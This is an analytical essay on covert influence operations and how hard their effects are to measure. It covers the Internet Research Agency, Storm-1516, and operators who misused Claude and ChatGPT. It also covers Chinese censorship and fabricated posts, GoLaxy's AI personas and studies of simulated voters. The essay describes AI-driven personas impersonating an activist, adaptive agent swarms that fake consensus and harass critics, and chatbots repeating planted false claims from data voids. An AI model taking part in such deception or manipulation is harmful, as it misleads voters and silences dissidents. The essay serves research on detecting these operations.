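The Zurich researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done. People who run an influence operation (a coordinated campaign to affect public opinion or debate, often with its source hidden) have no reason to reveal it. The public mostly learns about these operations from investigators, who can often establish what the operators produced and roughly how far it spread, but rarely whether it changed anyone's mind.

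### What investigators can see

Social media companies can see the IP addresses, devices and login patterns behind accounts on their platforms. As DiResta (2026) explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, these signals may show that a group of accounts operates from China, but not who runs it or whether the government directs it. Outside researchers see less of any one platform but can follow an operation across several. AI companies can now see some operations earlier, while the operators are still using a chatbot to plan and write. But as Anthropic acknowledges in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), AI companies lose sight of the material once it goes online.

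No one can directly observe how a covert influence campaign changes beliefs, and the before-and-after surveys and control groups used in experiments are rarely available. Likes and shares are a poor substitute, partly because fake accounts often like and share each other's posts.

Many investigators grade operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means that the content stayed within one community on one platform, and Category Four that it reached mainstream media. Category Five means that celebrities amplified it, and Category Six that it involved a policy response or call for violence. The scale mainly measures spread, so a false story on national television would rate Category Four even if no viewer believed it.

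Covert influence campaigns often post a lot but reach few people. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that the networks posted 705,864 tweets, of which about 84 percent received no likes.

### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The best-known operation is the Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 US presidential election. The agency was a company in St Petersburg financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, and its staff posed as Americans on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that the agency had published about 80,000 posts on the platform since 2015 and that up to 126 million people might have seen at least one.

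According to the US indictment of February 2018, the agency tracked the size of its audiences and the likes, comments and reposts it received. It could use these figures to see what attracted attention, but not what changed votes. The indictment also says that supervisors reviewed the content and criticized one employee for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for such changes in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign, and used the accounts each person followed to work out which posts they might have seen. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and exposure was highest among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant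 could have seen about 4 posts a day from those accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

This is good evidence against a large effect through Twitter. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because a sample of this size could not detect a shift of a few votes in a thousand, and strong Republicans could not have moved much further towards Donald Trump. The study did not cover Facebook or Instagram. A survey of attitudes would also have missed what happened in Houston in May 2016, when two of the agency's Facebook pages called opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic centre and real people came to both.

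### Storm-1516 and narrative laundering

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation active since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) links it to Russian military intelligence and reports that it may include former employees of Prigozhin's agency. In 2025, covert Russian operations overtook official state media as the largest source of false claims in NewsGuard's database of 400 such claims about the war in Ukraine. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) singles out Storm-1516 among these operations. In September 2026, Storm-1516 tried to undermine trust in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026).

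The operation invents stories and hides where they came from. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University call this narrative laundering in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023). The operators first place a story online, then use influencers to pass it to communities that would like it to be true. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it began, and by then it looks like an ordinary rumour.

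Linvill, Warren and their co-authors measured the result in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they discussed in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). Over a year and a half, they followed 11 invented stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, he had bought a villa in Egypt, and in another, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry.

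These stories contained words that people had almost never used alongside Zelenskyy's name. The researchers could therefore count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and calculate what share also mentioned, say, a yacht. Almost no posts mentioned both before the yacht story appeared, so nearly all later ones had to come from the story. In the week after a story's release, posts about it made up on average about 8 percent of all posts on X about Zelenskyy.

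That is a remarkable share for a fabrication, but a keyword count includes people who mock or debunk the story, since they have to use the same word, and it may include the operation's own accounts. The researchers chose well-documented stories, and those that failed were probably documented less, so the average for everything Storm-1516 produces may be lower. The figure also doesn't show that people talked less about other matters, because the story may have added posts without replacing any.

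Linvill argues that the operators are trying to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. Suppose opponents of the toll road invent a story that the builder gave the mayor a villa. A survey might find no change in average opinion, which the mathematical models track, because few residents believed the story or connected it with their view of tolls. But if the town talks about little else for a week, council members may conclude that voters are angry and postpone the decision.

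No one has shown that the 11 stories changed a decision in this way, but they can reach people who make decisions. Meduza reports that JD Vance, the US vice-president, repeated a story that Storm-1516 invented.

### What AI companies have found

AI has made this material easier to produce. Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used its chatbot Claude. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 accounts, used a script to generate false news in batches, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." In France, an advertising agency had Claude rewrite real news stories for about 70 invented local newspapers, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

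OpenAI published similar cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The first five rows of the table come from Anthropic, the sixth from OpenAI's February report and the last from its June report.

| Operation | Output | Observed reach | What the operators measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's fake newspapers | 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Category Two, little engagement | Nothing reported |
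| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Category Two | Likes and views that the fake accounts generated |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three | Nothing reported |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Category One | Nothing reported |
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts and posts | Category Four | Whether staff articles met set criteria |
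| Chinese "cyber special operations" | More than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, in one update | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments | Posts, shares and comments |
| Chinese posts on data centres and tariffs | Short comments and cartoons | Category One | Tests planned, no results reported |

Neither company measured an effect on opinion in any of these cases. Anthropic found little or no genuine engagement with most of the content it discovered. The material reached the most people when state media broadcast it on radio or television, which already had an audience.

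One of OpenAI's cases suggests why more text doesn't bring more readers. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample and their texts differed, but the result fits the previous section's argument that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness.

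Some operators got around this problem by reaching audiences that other people had built. A Russian-linked user wrote commentary that African news sites published under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who doesn't appear to exist. The social media posts had little impact, but the operation was rated at the low end of Category Four because of the articles. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more cases. A Russian group controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America. Its local employees did genuine research without knowing whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports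 that OpenAI rated the Russian group's operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

An elaborate front doesn't guarantee an audience, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed Israeli think tank that Russian users promoted with ChatGPT. The think tank featured copied academic work and its own index of national "sovereignty", but apparently reached few people.

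All these findings come from operations that an AI company caught. Some had little reach because the company stopped them early, and more skilful operators may have avoided detection. The companies also can't see how people use models that run on their own computers. The user behind the Chinese "cyber special operations" described teams that used DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese models with downloadable weights. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it.

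### Whether the operators learned from responses

Few of these operations had a working feedback loop. The Malaysian platform had dashboards, but they counted likes and views from the operation's own fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister. An operator could use these numbers to check how well the software was running, but not to learn anything about voters.

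The Chinese data-centre group had a more serious plan, set out in a document it uploaded to ChatGPT, to combine ordinary posts with Facebook advertisements and repeatedly test topics, formats and audiences. OpenAI does not report that the group ran these tests, and the posts OpenAI found got almost no response. The campaign against Takaichi did change its main hashtag to more natural Japanese after a few weeks, but the videos that carried it had at most four views each. With so few viewers, the operators had almost no data from which to learn what worked.

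Their internal reporting may have made this worse. The Russian operators in the Latin American case used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, which exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). People who report on their own success have a reason to exaggerate it, and a controller that receives inflated measurements will repeat methods that don't work.

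People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, ran the operation closest to a personal feedback loop. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. They also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The AI could respond to what each person wrote and benefit from the trust the activist had earned. The paid experiments with strangers never tested the effect of such trust. Anthropic doesn't know whether the operation persuaded anyone. A committee of people approved the content, so this was not a fully autonomous AI swarm.

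Storm-1516 could use commercial tools to count posts by keyword, as the Clemson researchers did, and so measure its effect on conversation, which is easier than measuring an effect on belief. Public reports don't show whether it does so. It has repeatedly made similar accusations, perhaps because it noticed that they worked, or perhaps only because the formula was convenient.

### The account network on X

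In late August 2026, X said it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming, for example, that data centres were raising household electricity bills. X didn't say what the other accounts were posting. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) reported that at least two of X's example images had also appeared in OpenAI's June report, which suggests a connection between the two networks.

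The number of accounts is an incomplete measure of capacity. It doesn't show how many posts the accounts published, how many people saw those posts or whether anyone changed their mind. OpenAI found no evidence that the related posts spread beyond the operation's own activity.

Even a clear rise in opposition to data centres would be hard to attribute to these accounts. Many Americans already disliked the facilities, and TechSpot cites a Bloomberg analysis that found electricity prices near some data centres had risen by up to 267 percent. When an operation repeats a complaint that people already have good reasons to make, public opinion may move the way the operators want without their help.

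### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a supposed student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, it had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account. The social network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

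The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview also cited sources that didn't mention it. The subject was a data void, meaning that no reliable information about it existed yet, so the tools had no rebuttal to find. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

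A chatbot's answer may seem more authoritative than a post from an unknown account. But NewsGuard tested only the tools' answers and did not measure how many voters asked them questions. No one has measured whether the video or the answers changed votes.

Studies of how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda have produced conflicting results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) found that leading chatbots do so much less often than earlier work had suggested, and that when they did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (GDI, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers (128 per model).

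Both results can be right if the problem is concentrated in subjects with little coverage. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked about such subjects, while Greene and Shapiro tested a broader range of questions about Ukraine. If so, an operator would have the best chance of getting a story into chatbots' answers in the first hours after it appears, before journalists have checked it.

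### Unproven effects or unmeasured ones

This evidence may mean that AI has made propaganda cheap to produce without making it effective. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta writes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. The 2022 Twitter data show that operators were already producing far more than anyone read before they had chatbots. If they lack attention, producing more articles will not help them much.

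The other interpretation is that researchers have been looking for the wrong effect. Public opinion surveys cannot detect a change in what officials think voters care about. They also miss the silencing of critics, which seems to have been a main purpose of the Chinese operations. According to the reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up after harassment. OpenAI could not verify most of these claims, but it found that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, and that searches for his name returned impostors, as the user had claimed. The harassment resembles the negative social reinforcement Chollet described, except that the attackers were paid.

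The first interpretation fits the mass-produced posts and fake newspapers better, and the second fits Storm-1516 and the harassment of dissidents better. But the second can easily become impossible to refute, because it is compatible with surveys that find no change in opinion. Researchers could test this interpretation by checking whether officials mention a subject more often after a planted story, or whether dissidents post less after an attack than similar people who weren't attacked. The Clemson study is a start because it measured the change in conversation directly, but it doesn't show what that change led to.

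## Governments that monitor and steer public opinion

Unlike a foreign operator with fake accounts, a government acting at home can order websites to delete posts, have its employees write others, and punish people for what they say. The idea of combining such powers with systematic measurement is almost as old as the electronic computer.

### A machine for governing

In December 1948, the newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher with training in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Wiener, a mathematician, had just introduced a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review in French. Dubarle imagined a "machine à gouverner" (governing machine) that would collect data on a society and calculate how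 it would probably develop, given average human psychology. He thought this might work for anything with some statistical regularity, including the economy and public opinion. In his view, a state with such a machine would be better informed than everyone it dealt with, and could leave them a choice between ruin and cooperation without using violence.

Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon, because people react to each result, which changes the rules of the game, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's re-election. He thought predictions could become stable only if most people stayed unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if they willingly left decisions to a few leaders. Seventy years later, Chollet's argument about social networks similarly depended on the human mind not adapting to what is done to it.

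Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He considered the machine far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that a group would use such machines to increase its control over everyone else, or that leaders would adopt equally mechanical techniques without any machine. He also considered an organization to be a machine if it uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", which fairly describes some of the Chinese propaganda work covered below.

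### Cybersyn in Chile

Chile's socialist government tried to build a feedback system for its factories between 1971 and 1973. President Salvador Allende had nationalized many large companies, and Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, the team had time on only one mainframe computer. It sent factory data to the computer through telex machines, including 400 that an earlier government had bought but never installed.

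Each factory reported once a day. In a longer article, Medina explains that engineers chose about five measures per factory, such as energy use and raw materials. They also recorded the share of workers who were absent, which they labelled "social unease". The software was designed to alert a factory's manager if a figure left its normal range. The manager would then have a set time to fix the problem before the alert went to the next level. But Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that the results went straight to the development agency and nobody notified the managers.

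The team planned to connect 30 companies by August 1972. By May 1973 the system covered more than 100, or 26.7 percent of nationalized industries. The team also built an operations room that never went into service, and its economic simulator stayed experimental. The useful part was the telex network. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to exchange about 2,000 messages a day and to coordinate about 200 trucks with loyal drivers while 40,000 drivers were on strike. The government survived the strike but fell to a military coup in September 1973.

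Cybersyn managed production and supplies, and its only indicator of how people felt was absenteeism, which was a rough one. Beer also wanted to measure the public's mood directly. P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk* quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov on a dial that citizens would turn at home to show how happy they were, so that the government could see the national mood after each decision. Beer intended the government to change its policy if reported happiness fell. A government that steers opinion could use the same dial, but would try to change people's opinions instead of the policy. Chilean opposition critics called even the factory system a form of surveillance.

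### Social management in China

China's leaders have tried to apply systems engineering to society as a whole. The Communist Party calls its process of shaping society and responding to it "social management". In *Programming China*, Hoffman (2017) compares this process to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious decisions. Hoffman says the party wants a self-regulating system that uses a feedback loop between party and society to deal with threats before they develop. Mao Zedong's "mass line" was an earlier version, in which officials were supposed to gather people's ideas, turn them into policy and bring the policy back to the people.

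In the Jamestown Foundation's *Managing the State*, Hoffman traces the engineering side to Qian Xuesen, often called the father of Chinese rocketry, who was already urging scholars in 1957 to apply such ideas to social problems. By the late 1970s, party theorists were drawing on complex systems theory to design a form of government that would restore the party's power after the Cultural Revolution. Security has remained part of the concept. In testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *China's Tech-Enhanced Authoritarianism* (2019), Hoffman noted that the party announced its new state security commission in 2013 in a paragraph on "social governance".

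This research is good evidence of what party leaders want but much weaker evidence that the system works. Hoffman argues that technology alone cannot solve the party's problems, and that the party will always need older tools such as propaganda and anti-corruption drives to keep its members loyal.

The party also relies on contractors. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), for-profit companies have become a built-in part of surveillance, censorship and propaganda because the party wanted to control more online discussion than its own institutions could manage. A contractor that both measures opinion and sells ways to change it has an incentive to report success.

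Social credit, the best-known of these projects, is mostly a collection of records and blacklists that courts and agencies keep on companies and individuals. Someone who ignores a court order to pay a debt, for example, may be unable to buy a plane ticket. Foreigners often misunderstand the system. China has no single national score that rates every citizen, though some cities have tried points schemes for residents. Sesame Credit, which many early reports confused with the government system, is a private company's commercial product. Social credit isn't designed to find out what people think. *It Is Not Like That Black Mirror Episode*, from The Scholar's Stage, notes that the party was enthusiastic about social credit in the early 2000s, long before the necessary technology existed, and quotes Hoffman's description of it as a technology-enhanced form of what the party had been doing for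 decades.

### Which posts the censors delete

Censorship acts on opinion more directly, and researchers have been able to measure it. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) had to record posts before they disappeared. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites and repeatedly checked which ones were still there. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

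Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts, usually within a day. They worked largely by hand, and a single website could employ up to 1,000 of them. They removed 24 percent of posts on topics that the researchers had classed in advance as highly sensitive, not much more than the 16 or 17 percent they removed on other topics.

A better predictor of deletion was whether an event might bring people together outside the government's control. The researchers found 87 surges of discussion, identified the event behind each, and compared the deletion rate during the surge with the rate at other times. For events such as protests, the rate was 27 percentage points higher on average during the surge. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. During protests, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that criticized it. They also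 removed a false rumour that iodized salt protects against radiation, which had caused panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

The main objection is that the study covers only posts that appeared online, so it misses self-censorship and posts that keyword filters blocked. King and colleagues acknowledge that these may be the cases the government cares about most. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the study's view with that of other scholars, who argue that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership, so they can't show how much criticism censors tolerate today.

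### Posts that change the subject

The Chinese government writes social media posts as well as deleting other people's. Journalists and scholars long believed that members of the "50-cent party", supposedly paid half a yuan per comment, argued online with the government's critics. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, checked this with emails leaked by an anonymous blogger from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014. More than 200 government agencies had written 99.3 percent of them, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone was paid half a yuan per comment.

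Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. A random sample of 200 contained no arguments with critics and no taunting of foreign countries. The researchers estimate that about 80 percent of the full set was "cheerleading", such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Employees might have sent their superiors only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also collected nearly 168,000 posts directly from 498 of the accounts. Only about 6 percent of these were argumentative.

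To study other counties, the researchers had to guess which accounts belonged to government writers. They tested their guesses by sending account holders a friendly private message asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance" or online commenting. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspected government writers said yes, close to the 57 percent of known writers from the leaked emails and far above the 19 percent of users who were probably not government writers. Only 6.5 percent of the people contacted replied.

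The study's most quoted figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is less secure because it is extrapolated from one district, Zhanggong. The calculation also uses two different counts of internet users in the surrounding province, about 20 million at one step and 14.7 million at the next. Applying Zhanggong's rate of 0.53 posts per internet user directly to the country's 618 million users would give about 328 million posts. The researchers estimate that 212 million of the 448 million posts were on commercial sites, where they made up roughly 1 in 380 of about 80 billion posts. The published figure of 1 in 178 appears to include posts on government sites too.

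The timing of the posts suggests that their purpose was distraction. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the district office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang. At 8 p.m. it reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development. The office had noticed a problem, acted and reported back within two and a half hours, but it reported only its own output, and the emails that King and colleagues describe give no sign that it tried to measure how far the posts distracted readers. King and colleagues could not measure this either.

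### What the GoLaxy documents show

People wrote the Zhanggong posts; the researchers looked for signs of bots and found none. GoLaxy, a Beijing company, says it can automate this kind of work. In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University revealed they had obtained the company's internal documents, and the following month the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the release of nearly 400 pages.

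In public, GoLaxy offers to analyse public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. But in the documents, it claims that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can target individual users and reshape public opinion on the government's behalf, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a process in which the company builds profiles from social media data and uses them to engage people through AI personas that adapt to the target. This process would be a complete feedback loop for each person.

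The evidence is strongest for the profiling. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting US lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. But a profile shows only that GoLaxy collected data about someone, not that it sent that person anything.

It is less clear what GoLaxy has actually used. Benson and Goldstein wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the company was "already undertaking such operations", and they told Lawfare about operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and at Taiwan. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported only that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI in the two places. The Hong Kong protests predate ChatGPT, so a campaign from that time is little evidence of what the company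 can do with modern language models.

The government's role is also uncertain. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. The list of GoLaxy's intelligence and military clients comes from the company itself. Cambridge Analytica also made impressive claims to clients, and British investigators later concluded that it had exaggerated. To show that GoLaxy's system works, researchers would need to trace accounts to the company and measure how people responded to them. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) reported that the Chinese users whom OpenAI caught writing posts aimed at Americans had little or no apparent effect.

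Recent evidence about other governments is weaker. The pro-government posts in Kenya and the Malaysian election platform that Anthropic found may have served governments, but neither case proves that a government ordered the work.

### Distorted measurements

The table compares the cases as feedback loops.

| Case | What it measures | Who decides | What it acts on | How it measures success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
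| Cybersyn | Daily production and absenteeism | Factory managers, then senior officials | Production, supplies and transport | The next day's figures |
| Chinese censorship | Posts and surges of discussion | Websites and officials | Which posts stay online | Not visible to outsiders |
| Zhanggong's fabricated posts | Popular posts and unrest | Propaganda offices | What else people see | Number of posts written |
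| Social credit | Debts, court orders and violations | Courts and agencies | Access to services such as travel | Compliance, not opinion |
| GoLaxy, by its own account | Social media profiles and sentiment | The company and its clients | Messages from AI personas | Not established |

Cybersyn had the most reliable measurements, because a factory's output can be counted. Opinion is harder to measure, especially where people have reason to hide it. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's views under social pressure preference falsification. Suppose 60 percent of a town opposes a toll road, but half of the opponents are afraid and say they support it. Officials will measure 30 percent opposition. If the police then arrest a protester and three quarters of the opponents start to pretend, measured opposition will fall to 15 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, but officials who rely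 on this measurement will conclude that the arrest reduced opposition, and they will make more arrests.

The survey of government writers gives a rough idea of how common such concealment can be. More than four in ten of the known writers who replied did not admit to the work, even though the question was flattering and was sent privately. They had a professional reason to lie, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary citizens.

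Censors can read a post before deleting it, but the deletion teaches other people what not to write, which may be one reason to tolerate complaints. King and colleagues suggest that criticism gives the central government useful information for managing local leaders. Those leaders, however, can benefit from concealing unrest as well as from preventing it, because the number of protests in their area counts in their formal evaluations.

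Fabricated posts make measurements of public opinion less accurate. The researchers estimate that more than half of these posts appear on government websites, where officials might otherwise look for the public's views. The Zhanggong office received copies of its employees' posts and could have excluded them from any count. But a national agency or contractor that measures sentiment across the whole internet might not know which posts to exclude.

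Officials could try to infer hidden opinions from other behaviour, as models already infer party support from non-political comments. But they would have to train and check such a model on people whose real views they knew, and fear makes those people hard to find. Letting everyone complain safely would produce better data. It would also show opponents of the toll road how many others agree with them, the kind of discovery the censors in the 2011 study seemed most anxious to prevent.

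## What more capable AI could add, and who would hold the influence

Officials who punish critics find it hard to learn what people think. A chatbot company can learn this more easily because users volunteer their problems and opinions. More capable AI could help an operator sense opinion, predict responses, influence people and improve with experience. Researchers have tested some of these abilities on real people. They have built software for others but never tested it on anyone's political views, and several of the most alarming claims are still forecasts.

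### Reading beliefs from conversation

Language models can already infer things people haven't said, such as which party they support. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Peters and colleagues in which models inferred people's main personality traits from free-form chats, and did so better than earlier software trained for that purpose.

An assistant with a memory can build a profile of its user through ordinary use. For the eight-week study of stealth persuasion, Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document", so that the new assistant could take over their preferences and instructions.

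To steer opinion, however, an operator has to detect changes in it that are often only a point or two. None of this research shows that a model can do that from ordinary conversation. Random errors would average out over millions of users, but some errors would come from the persuasion itself. If a chatbot keeps mentioning that a toll road shortens journeys, users may repeat the claim without supporting the road any more than before, and a model classifying their messages could wrongly label this as increased support. The operator would still need surveys to check whether opinion had changed.

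### Testing messages on simulated people

A campaign could also use a language model to simulate how voters would respond to a message. It would describe a person to the model, ask a survey question with and without the message, and compare the answers.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4's predictions on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. They remained accurate for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

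The predictions ranked effects more accurately than they estimated their size. Steve Bickley, of the Australian university QUT, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones. If two messages raise support by 1 and 2 points, a model might predict 2 and 4. A campaign would still choose the better message but might spend too much on it. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such messages may still rank existing ones.

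Simulated people seem much less reliable about behaviour. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a test in which three small, older language models simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The language models guessed individual answers almost as well as simple statistical models, with average errors of about 25 points on a 100-point scale. But their estimates of how much the messages had influenced people were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models. Showing the language models examples from similar respondents made the simulated answers more realistic but raised one model's error about the effect on climate action from 8 to 44 points.

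Part of the reason is that simulated people act on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. The correlation between climate belief and climate action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those that GPT-4o-mini simulated. An operator who relied on such a simulation would tend to assume that changing people's opinions also changes their behaviour, but the petition experiments give some reason to doubt this.

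Simulating one particular person is harder than predicting an average. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models had to predict each participant's opinion after reading. When they knew the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias, although they still missed by 0.6 to 0.8 of a step on a five-step scale. Without the starting opinion, all six failed, and knowing details such as the person's age and personality did not consistently help. The simulated people changed their minds more often than real people, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

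That last result seems to conflict with GPT-4's success at ranking messages. The most likely explanation is that Ashokkumar and colleagues predicted averages over samples, while Pohl and colleagues compared comments that people disagreed about. Microtargeting depends on such disagreement. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects from 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

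Richer data can improve the simulations. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes earlier research that built a simulated version of each of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This test covered existing opinions, so it is weak evidence that the simulations could predict how a message would change them. Simulated audiences may therefore be most useful to whoever already has data on real ones. A platform could start from its users' behaviour and check the predictions on a small sample of them, while a new campaign would have to collect the data and recruit the sample.

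### Swarms of AI agents

Someone who doesn't run a platform can't reorder its feed, but can fill it with posts from accounts they control. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Platforms often caught older bot networks because many accounts posted the same text at the same times. Each account in a swarm could have its own style and schedule.

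They worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe. If a swarm joined a town's parenting, cycling and business groups and praised the toll road in each, the road might look popular with everyone. The swarm could also harass the road's opponents with messages that look spontaneous and adapt to each reply.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute the Internet Research Agency's lack of measurable effect in 2016 partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency's posts mostly reached strong partisans who already agreed with them, and more labour would not have changed that. An AI swarm would do better only if other communities accepted its accounts, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

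*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, separates what AI might do from what has been documented. It describes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write content, and at the second, they direct many synthetic personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets based on the responses, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves. The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Most operations that AI companies have reported fit the first two levels. The Iranian exile group whose AI held conversations in an activist's name partly fit the third, but a committee approved its content.

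Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with AI supplying volume and translation while people supply accounts, local knowledge and credibility. One reason is that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so their personas may make revealing mistakes. The same weakness affects the software platforms use to detect these personas, so it doesn't clearly favour the defenders.

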